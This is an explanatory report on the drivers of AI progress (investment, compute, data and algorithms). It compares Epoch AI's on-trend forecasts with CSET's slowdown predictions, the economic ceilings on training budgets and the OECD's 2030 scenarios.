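# Why AI progress is expected to continue: investment, hardware and data, and what security forecasts build on them

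## The argument from growing inputs, and the terms it uses

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a single argument: AI systems have improved because developers put more and more money, computing hardware, data and research into them, and these inputs are still growing, so the systems will keep improving. Companies use this argument to decide how many data centres to build, and analysts who write for defence ministries and intelligence agencies use it to predict what armed forces will be able to do.

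Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center written for the head of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. They named four drivers of progress: rising computing performance, large datasets, better methods of machine learning (in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules), and commercial investment. They expected these together to deliver rapid progress "for at least another decade", or until at least 2027. By their account, most experts thought that progress would continue and even accelerate. They doubted that chip makers could keep shrinking transistors, but from the four drivers together they predicted military effects on the scale of those of nuclear weapons and aircraft.

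Two years later, James Johnson (2019) repeated the list in the article *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, citing Allen and Chan. He thought computing performance, data and methods all mattered, but "above all" he credited the rapid growth of commercial interest and investment. He used the board game Go to illustrate the pace of progress. In 2014 a leading designer of Go programs expected it to take another ten years for a computer to beat a human champion, but researchers at Google's DeepMind achieved this about a year later. This example shows that one expert's forecast was too cautious, but it does not show which driver was responsible, and Johnson gives no figure to support putting investment first.

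### From money to weapons

In this argument, the four drivers act one after another. Investors and companies put up money. Developers spend it on chips, data centres to house them, and data. They then use the best methods they know to turn the chips and data into a system with some useful ability, such as writing software or picking out vehicles in satellite pictures. Companies and armed forces build that ability into products and weapons.

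This chain starts with commercial investment. Computing performance belongs to the step from money to chips, because it determines how much calculation a given sum will buy. Developers also need large datasets at that stage, although they collect much of their data from the internet. Better methods belong to the next step, from chips and data to ability. None of these factors concerns the last step, from ability to weapons.

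That is a considerable gap in a forecast of warfare, as Johnson's own account shows. He regarded AI as closer to electricity or radar than to a weapon, because it multiplies the force of other systems and has few strategic effects by itself. It is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so much of the work happens in firms whose customers are not soldiers. In a note, he listed three things likely to slow its spread among armed forces: the supply of processors, the complexity of the methods, and the resources and skill needed to put the software into service. Even if every input kept growing, a conclusion about war would still depend on the further premise that armed forces can obtain and use the new abilities.

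More recent work divides the inputs differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, names three drivers: computing power, algorithmic advances and data. Investment is not on the list because it pays for the other three. Much of it is capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Some of the biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

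The chain is also a loop, because products earn money that developers can spend on more chips. According to the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown recently partly because rising revenue and funding have let them add computing power faster than the world as a whole.

### What developers build, and what they build it from

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The model attempts an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better.

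The first and longest stage of training exposes the model to an enormous amount of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it based on its scores. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

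Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. For a decade most gains came from larger training runs, but since 2024 developers have also made large gains by letting models compute for longer during inference. These models, called reasoning models, work through intermediate steps before they answer, so their performance depends partly on how much computation the user or company will pay for each time.

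Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system, and also the hardware that supplies it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to match that. The size of a training run is given as a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. The total for a finished model does not include all the compute its developer uses, since most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development, including experiments that lead to no product.

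Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Epoch AI's sales tables count an A100, from the previous generation, as slightly less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed, which is higher than the speed it reaches in daily operation.

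Developers count text data in tokens, which are chunks of text that are often part of a word. Training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points, and some of the newer data is synthetic, meaning that AI models produced it instead of people.

Methods are harder to count, so they are usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's method needed 9 units of compute to reach a certain test score and this year's needs 3, efficiency has tripled. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions.

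The inputs are linked to ability by a scaling law, a formula fitted to past results that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, model size and data grow. Typically, each tenfold increase in training compute brings a predictable improvement. Researchers have seen this pattern hold as models grew a millionfold, but no theorem guarantees that it will continue. The formula also predicts only technical error, not how useful a model will be to a customer or a military commander.

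### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on AI state growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time, and the two are easy to convert. Suppose a quantity multiplies by g every year. After t years it has multiplied by gᵗ, so it has doubled when gᵗ = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

The doubling time in months is 12 times the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Something that grows 2.5x a year therefore doubles about every 9 months (12 × 0.693 / 0.916), and something that grows 3.3x a year doubles about every 7 months (12 × 0.693 / 1.194). Conversely, the annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

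Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives several of the relevant rates. The table lists them alongside others, with missing doubling times calculated from the formula.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
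| Total computing capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2x to 6x | 12 to 4.6 months | Bengio and colleagues |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5x | 9 months | Bengio and colleagues |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 21 months | Epoch AI |

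In these rows, total capacity has grown faster (3.3x a year) than quarterly sales (2.5x) because total capacity accumulates past sales and the two rates cover different periods. Epoch AI found that sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, before settling at 2.5x a year. The average for total capacity still includes that surge. If sales keep growing at 2.5x, growth in total capacity will gradually fall towards 2.5x as well. There are hints that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

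The length of the period matters as much as the rate. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. At 5x a year, these correspond to three years of growth (5³ = 125) and five (5⁵ = 3,125), so counting two more years multiplies the result by 25.

The table also allows a rough check of Johnson's "above all". Growth in compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in what a dollar buys, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the 5x that Epoch AI reports. Counted in doublings, spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth. The fraction is approximate because the periods do not match exactly, but on these numbers Johnson was right about hardware, since spending has contributed more to the growth in compute than better chips have. It is less clear whether he was right about AI progress as a whole,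 because an efficiency gain of 2x to 6x a year could contribute anywhere from less than half as much as the growth in compute to somewhat more than it. Money also helps to produce those gains, since it pays for researchers and their experiments.

The argument therefore requires spending to keep rising, not just stay high. At 5x a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. If developers held their training budgets level from now on, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years. Under a scaling law, the improvement that now comes from 17 months of compute growth would take just as long, unless better methods made up the difference.

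The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Because this growth is linear, these figures give no doubling time for ability, even though the inputs grew exponentially over the same period.

### Three views of where the argument leads

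The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues reproduce these scenarios and treat all four as plausible. Counting a stall as an extreme slowdown reduces them to three views.

On the first view, progress continues on trend because the inputs can keep growing at about their present rates until 2030. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the potential bottlenecks and judged that each could probably be overcome. Those who expect a slowdown think some input will run short or bring smaller returns. Epoch AI has itself described one way this could happen. The leading developers could come to hold so much of the world's compute that they can grow only as fast as total production, at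 a time when capital expenditure on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Those who expect progress to speed up think AI systems will do a growing share of AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

These views differ on questions of fact. People disagree about whether investors and governments will keep paying larger bills, whether chips will keep improving in performance per dollar, and whether factories can make enough chips and power grids can supply the electricity to run them. They also disagree about how long training data can keep growing, how much another tenfold increase in compute would improve AI's abilities, and how much AI can speed up the work of its own developers. Military forecasters must also judge whether abilities that companies develop for civilian customers will reach armed forces in a form they can use.

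## The case that progress continues on trend

The most detailed case that AI will keep improving at roughly its present pace comes from two reports by Epoch AI. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that the world's chip factories, power grids and data could support by 2030. *AI in 2030* (September 2025) extends the argument to money and to the abilities that extra compute would bring. Google DeepMind commissioned the 2025 report and has a stake in the answer because it trains frontier models, though Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own.

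### Extending the line

The 2025 report starts from the claim that compute is the main driver of AI progress. Epoch AI accepts that methods and data matter too, but argues that the most valuable new methods have been general ones that let developers use more compute. It also expects developers to run short of compute before data. If better methods turn out not to need more compute, AI could improve faster than the report predicts.

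Forecasters who extrapolate trends measure how fast a quantity has grown, look for the causes, and assume that the growth will continue unless something obvious stands in its way. This method puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a change. Epoch AI defends it by its record. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, and a forecaster who extended that trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well.

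That is a single test over four years, and the trend is unusually fast. According to Epoch AI, mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year at its peak, solar capacity 1.5x and human genome sequencing 3.3x, over periods of seven to nine years. Training compute has already sustained its growth for longer than that. The trend may be more durable than those were, or it may be overdue to slow.

At these rates, the largest model of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train. The largest cluster of chips in 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much calculation. Epoch AI then worked out what such a training run would require and looked for obstacles.

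| Input | What the trend requires by 2030 | Why Epoch AI thinks it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A cluster costing about $200 billion | Developers' revenue, growing about 3x a year, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Chips | Much larger clusters | Total capacity grows 2.3x a year, and one frontier run uses only about 2.5% of it |
| Data | Datasets that keep growing, though perhaps more slowly than the recent 2.7x a year | Images, video and synthetic data can supplement human text, which may run out |
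| Electricity | About 10 gigawatts (GW) for the largest run, more than nearly any power plant produces | Developers can spread a run over several sites and add solar power, batteries or gas generators |

The figures for chips leave less room than they seem to. A training run that grows faster than total capacity takes a larger share of it every year. If the share was 2.5% in 2025 and runs do not get longer, then by 2030 it will be

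2.5% × (annual growth of the run ÷ annual growth of total capacity)⁵

If total capacity grows 2.3x a year, a training run growing 4x a year would occupy about 40% of the world's AI chips by 2030. A run growing 5x a year would need about 120%, which is impossible. If total capacity instead grows 3.3x a year, the more recent figure, the run growing 5x would need about 20%. That share rises to 80% if capacity growth falls to 2.5x a year, the current growth rate of chip sales. So the trend can last until 2030 only if chip production keeps growing very fast or one developer controls a very large share of the world's AI chips.

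Developers might also choose to train less, even if they could afford more. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 report, considers two possible reasons. First, more efficient algorithms could reduce the need for compute. But efficiency has been improving the whole time compute has grown, and further gains would probably encourage developers to use more compute. Second, companies could move their chips from training to inference.

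According to Epoch AI, past results suggest that training a model with ten times the compute reduces the inference compute needed for a given quality of output about tenfold. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. It could get the same output from 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. As long as this relationship holds, a developer that neglected training would waste most of its compute.

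### The loop from ability to revenue to investment

Continued progress depends on investment, which Epoch AI calls a key uncertainty. It argues that revenue from more capable models helps pay for the next, larger cluster. At each stage, developers can point to what the previous one earned, so nobody has to commit hundreds of billions of dollars without evidence of returns.

Epoch AI used a simple model of the American economy to see whether the market could be large enough. In the model, people can do about 34% of work tasks remotely. Economic output would rise by 1–2% if AI doubled output on a tenth of those tasks, and by 6–10% if it doubled output on half of them. The model does not estimate when these gains would occur. Epoch AI points out that investors can spend well ahead of returns, as they did with the internet. Online sales took about a decade to match what information technology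 companies had invested in 1999.

The dotcom crash fell within that decade, which weakens the precedent. The loop can also reverse. If a new generation of models disappoints customers, revenue and investment fall, and the next generation gets less compute. The argument therefore shows that continued growth is self-consistent, but not that it would survive a shock. The loop was still running in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page listed Anthropic's spending on compute as growing 4x a year and OpenAI's as growing 3x.

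### The largest training run the world could supply

The 2024 report dealt with physical limits and left aside whether anyone would pay. For each limit, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one developer could get about 10–40% of the available power or chips. Epoch AI thought each range below was 80% likely to contain the true value.

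| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, without synthetic data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the run | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

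Epoch AI estimated how much power the trend would require by scaling up from an existing training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts, and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to less precise numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would divide the power needed by 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

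The assumption about longer runs now looks doubtful. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI has used this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. By 2025, Epoch AI was citing reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs don't get longer, the 2024 calculation gives about 17 GW for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For a run half that size, it gives 8.5 GW, close to the 10 GW in the 2025 report.

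Delays inside a training run are a less familiar limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A neural network processes data one layer at a time, because each layer needs the output of the layer before. In training, the data passes forward through all the layers, and then information about the error passes back. Each layer takes four large multiplications in each direction. On the Nvidia hardware that Epoch AI examined, each multiplication takes at least 14 microseconds (millionths of a second), mostly because the chips that share the work have to exchange results. The eight multiplications therefore take at least 110 microseconds per layer, however many chips the developer buys.

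Developers reduce the problem by processing many tokens at once, in a batch. But beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the model very little, so a larger dataset means more batches, one after another. The shortest possible training time is therefore

delay per layer × number of layers × (tokens in the dataset ÷ tokens per batch)

Epoch AI assumed a delay of 120 microseconds, batches of 60 million tokens and at most nine months of training. The largest model that fits these limits has about 700 trillion weights. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, it would train on 14 quadrillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the total is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁴) × (1.4 × 10¹⁶), or about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The limit is lower when chips in many separate servers have to communicate, and higher if larger models can use larger batches. Even the bottom of the final range is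 15 times 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and growing by that factor would take about two more years at 4x a year.

The tightest of the four limits sets the size of a training run. Epoch AI gave each uncertain quantity a range of values and linked those that tend to move together. For example, companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest heavily in power too. Combining the four limits, Epoch AI estimated that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Power was most likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

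OpenAI's GPT models allow a check of the arithmetic. GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) about 2 × 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as much. Another 10,000-fold increase, to 2 × 10²⁹, would take ln 10,000 ÷ ln 4, or about 6.6 years, at 4x a year, which from 2023 means 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI started from Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ and applied six years of growth at 4.1x, which comes to 1.8 × 10²⁹. The arithmetic is right, but the central estimate of what is feasible is almost exactly what the trend requires, which leaves no margin.

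### Why the growth figures for 2030 differ

Published figures for the growth in training compute by 2030 range from about 125-fold to 10,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The 10,000-fold figure starts from GPT-4, while the 1,000-fold figure in Epoch AI's 2025 report starts from the leading models of 2025. The assumed yearly growth rate also matters. Five years of growth at 4x a year gives about 1,000-fold, while the higher figure from Bengio and colleagues, about 3,000-fold, assumes 5x a year.

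Grok 4 is a useful common baseline for all of them. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in July 2025. Its training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

| Growth from Grok 4 | Resulting run (FLOP) | Compared with the 2024 estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | About a third |
| 1,000-fold | 5 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 times |
| 3,000-fold | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 7.5 times |

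The 1,000-fold figure does not fit this base well. Epoch AI paired it with a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, only 200 times the compute used for Grok 4, so it must have been comparing against a typical leading model, not the largest. Bengio and colleagues get 3,000-fold by continuing the trend, and describe 125-fold as possible without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. The lower figure is safer for planning, though they also consider growth at the current rate technically feasible until about 2030.

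Had the record kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but no known run had come near that. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so larger runs may well have taken place in private. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether training compute has stayed on trend.

Even if compute keeps growing on trend, AI could develop in very different ways. Bengio and colleagues describe the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 as follows, and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

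| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer but is poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long digital tasks under general direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
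| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks but mostly lags behind them at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved at a rising rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Epoch AI's case is most relevant to the third scenario, but growing compute is compatible with all four. Progress could stall because chips or money run short, which Epoch AI thinks is avoidable, or because larger training runs stop producing better models.

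### What the line cannot predict

Epoch AI says its method cannot predict when AI will reach general intelligence, meaning the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks hardest for AI. On some tasks, AI had shown little or no improvement by 2025, so there was no trend to extrapolate. New methods can also bring sudden gains, as reasoning models did. Epoch AI therefore presents its forecasts as a minimum, covering tasks on which AI was already improving and would probably improve further.

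Another weakness of Epoch AI's ability forecasts is that they cannot show how much ability would be lost if compute grew more slowly. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores to date against time, without including compute. The forecasts therefore assume that whatever raised scores in the past, including compute growth, will continue at the same pace.

By late 2026, AI had overtaken several of the forecasts in mathematics. Epoch AI thought that AI could solve FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard problems, "as early as 2027". The experts cited by Bengio and colleagues were more cautious, giving AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI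 mathematics has fallen!*

In 2025, Epoch AI saw little improvement on some tasks, including proving new theorems, and called autonomous proofs of substantive results only "plausible" before 2030. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

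These misses fit Epoch AI's description of its forecasts as a minimum, but they also show that growth in inputs is a poor guide to particular abilities. By Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, compute was still growing about as fast as it had assumed, but AI's progress in mathematics was years ahead of some expert forecasts. Mathematics also suits AI training because a computer can check many answers and proofs automatically, which gives developers a cheap and reliable signal for reinforcement learning. Forecasts are less likely to underestimate progress by as much in work where success is slow or expensive to check, such as drug development. Epoch AI expected the medicines approved by 2030 to be ones already in trials in 2025.

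## The case that progress slows

AI developers' spending on compute has been growing several-fold a year, while the economy grows by a few per cent. At that rate, the spending would eventually take up the whole economy, so its growth has to slow at some point. Forecasters disagree about when this will happen and how much AI progress would slow as a result.

### A trend line that outgrew the economy

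In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, made an early attempt to estimate when the slowdown would come. They started from a 2018 finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. They thought this pace had roughly held until GPT-3 in 2020.

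The cost estimates were based on the prices Google charged customers to rent its AI chips. Training a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $450 million. Extending the line gave the following dates.

| Date | Cost of training one model on the trend line |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
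| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, or 2.2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the share that the Apollo programme took each year |
| June 2026 | All of US GDP |

Cheaper chips hardly change these dates. When the cost doubles every 3.4 months, halving the price of compute delays them by only 3.4 months. The projected cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

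They expected chips to run short at about the same time. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, though they thought this figure was probably too high. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed this by only a year.

Their other concern was the difficulty of running huge clusters. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Nvidia's Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in 2021, trained on 4,480 chips, and a single copy of it took up 280 of them. The chips had to keep exchanging results, which caused congestion, and Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

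They did not think better methods could make up the difference. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell 25-fold, while the compute used by the largest models grew 300,000-fold. They therefore expected progress to slow but not stop, and to come more from efficient methods and single-purpose systems. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's chips.

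If that was right, a government would gain more from skilled researchers than from outspending its rivals on hardware. Lohn and Musser advised the United States to invest in AI education, admit more foreign researchers and give academics technical training along with computing time. They also warned that AI research would suffer if a few rich organisations kept the largest models to themselves.

### What ten times the budget buys

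Nearly two years later, another CSET paper on the subject, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), converted the compute behind OpenAI's published results on 23 programming problems into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. A model trained for $10 million solved the problems in about 64% of attempts, and one trained for $100 million in about 74%. Extending the curve gave roughly 80% for $1 billion and 91% for $1 trillion.

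A system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had already scored 94.4%, the record at the time. Reaching that score through scale alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars on Lohn's curve. He concluded that inventive use of existing models could achieve more than a larger budget. He also thought diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more, and he found that a bent line fitted the compute data for the largest models much better than a straight one.

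The example makes the returns look smaller than they may be in practice. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as it approaches that limit. The tenfold budget cut failures from 36 to 26 in every hundred attempts. If a job consists of ten such problems and fails when any one goes wrong, the chance of finishing it rises from about 1% (0.64¹⁰) to 5% (0.74¹⁰). Lohn himself pointed out that small improvements might suddenly make complex tasks possible.

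### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute cannot keep doubling every 3.4 months (2022) | Correct |
| Traffic between chips is arguably the main obstacle to larger models (2022) | Wrong |
| Progress will depend far less on massive increases in compute (2022) | Wrong |
| Growth in compute is slowing (2023) | Correct about the 2010s pace, but growth then held at about 5x a year |
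| Companies are becoming reluctant to spend more (2023) | Wrong |
| Ingenuity can achieve more than a larger budget (2023) | Correct in several cases, including reasoning models |

Lohn and Musser's first and safest prediction, that training compute could not keep growing 11.5x a year, was right. By June 2026, that trend would have required a training run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times the largest known run. But compute kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has still grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The end of the earlier trend did not show that developers would have to turn to other approaches.

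They were also writing before ChatGPT. They judged what was affordable by comparison with public science projects, which have no paying customers, whereas AI companies soon had many. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

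Engineers have also learned to run much larger clusters. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay, puts the training of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 at about 100,000 chips each, more than 20 times as many as Megatron-Turing used. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though a developer need not use a whole site for one training run.

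The advice to put talent first was only partly right. Better methods still bring large gains, and finding them takes skilled researchers, but a country that neglected hardware would have missed the input that grew fastest. The warning about concentration was sound. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

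### When the economy becomes the limit

The same arithmetic applies to today's slower trend, but with later dates. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has roughly doubled every year since 2019, and Pilz and colleagues project that it will reach $200 billion in June 2030. The investment firm PIMCO treats $1.2 trillion as about 4% of US GDP, which implies annual output of about $30 trillion. If the hardware cost keeps doubling after 2030, it will soon equal a large share of that output.

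| Year | Cost of the leading cluster | Share of US output today |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $200 billion | 0.7% |
| 2031 | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| 2032 | $800 billion | 2.7% |
| 2033 | $1.6 trillion | 5.3% |
| 2034 | $3.2 trillion | 10.7% |

One company's cluster would thus pass Apollo's yearly share of the economy in 2032 and a tenth of US output in 2034. By 2038 it would cost more than the country's entire output. Economic growth of 3% a year would delay the 10% mark by about four months. Reusing old chips would put off the same yearly bill by only one year, since a company that doubles its cluster every year still has to buy half of it new.

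People who expect rapid growth until 2030 often expect slower growth afterwards, because training costs are rising too fast to sustain. In *Slowdown After 2028*, for example, the cost of a leading training system rises 2.35x a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay treats the 2028 figure as barely plausible and the 2030 figure as out of reach unless AI has become far more capable by then. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of two, the dates would move by only a year.

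By the essay's figures, training compute would grow 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x once budgets stop growing and only better chips add compute. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. One reader replied that chip production would keep expanding and put the later rate at 1.56x a year, which would cut the 22 years to about 17.

The ceiling could rise if AI makes the economy grow faster. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, asked whether AI's growing share of GDP would speed up growth or absorb capital without a matching rise in productivity, ending in an economic "AI winter". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a similar danger among the best evidence against accelerating progress: productivity may grow too slowly to pay for ever larger AI research budgets, so that developers "run out of GDP". Even small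 delays in deploying models would slow revenue and therefore the growth of compute.

Growth could also slow well before money runs out. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that growth will slow if investors wait to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next, because larger expansions take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years to build. Once spending reaches around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

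Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase adds about a year to this wait. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than around 2030 as its growth rate implied at the time. The estimate is rough, and some projects can go much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far the signs of a slowdown are mild. OpenAI's capacity grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that the company's plans imply about 2.5x a year until the end of 2027.

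Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI found that their length had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If chips and clusters improved as before but runs stayed the same length, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Slower growth in compute need not slow improvement in AI's abilities as much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, which grows about 10x a year. Compute for the largest training runs grows about 4x a year, and better algorithms account for the remaining 2.5x. If compute growth fell to 1.4x and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 3.5x a year, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 12.

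AI capabilities can also improve faster or slower while compute grows at a steady rate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, less than half as fast as the frontier has improved since reasoning models arrived, though training compute grew at about the same rate throughout.

Technical difficulties can also start a slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a slow scenario in which developers struggle to build systems that keep learning after training, and reasoning models do not transfer their skills to new kinds of task as well as hoped. Investors then see lower returns, which slows the growth of compute.

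The 22-month estimate has a weak point. Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a compute slowdown would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect, measuring ability by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

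The model makes two assumptions:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is the quality of algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. F is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If C and E grow at the same rate, then

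growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

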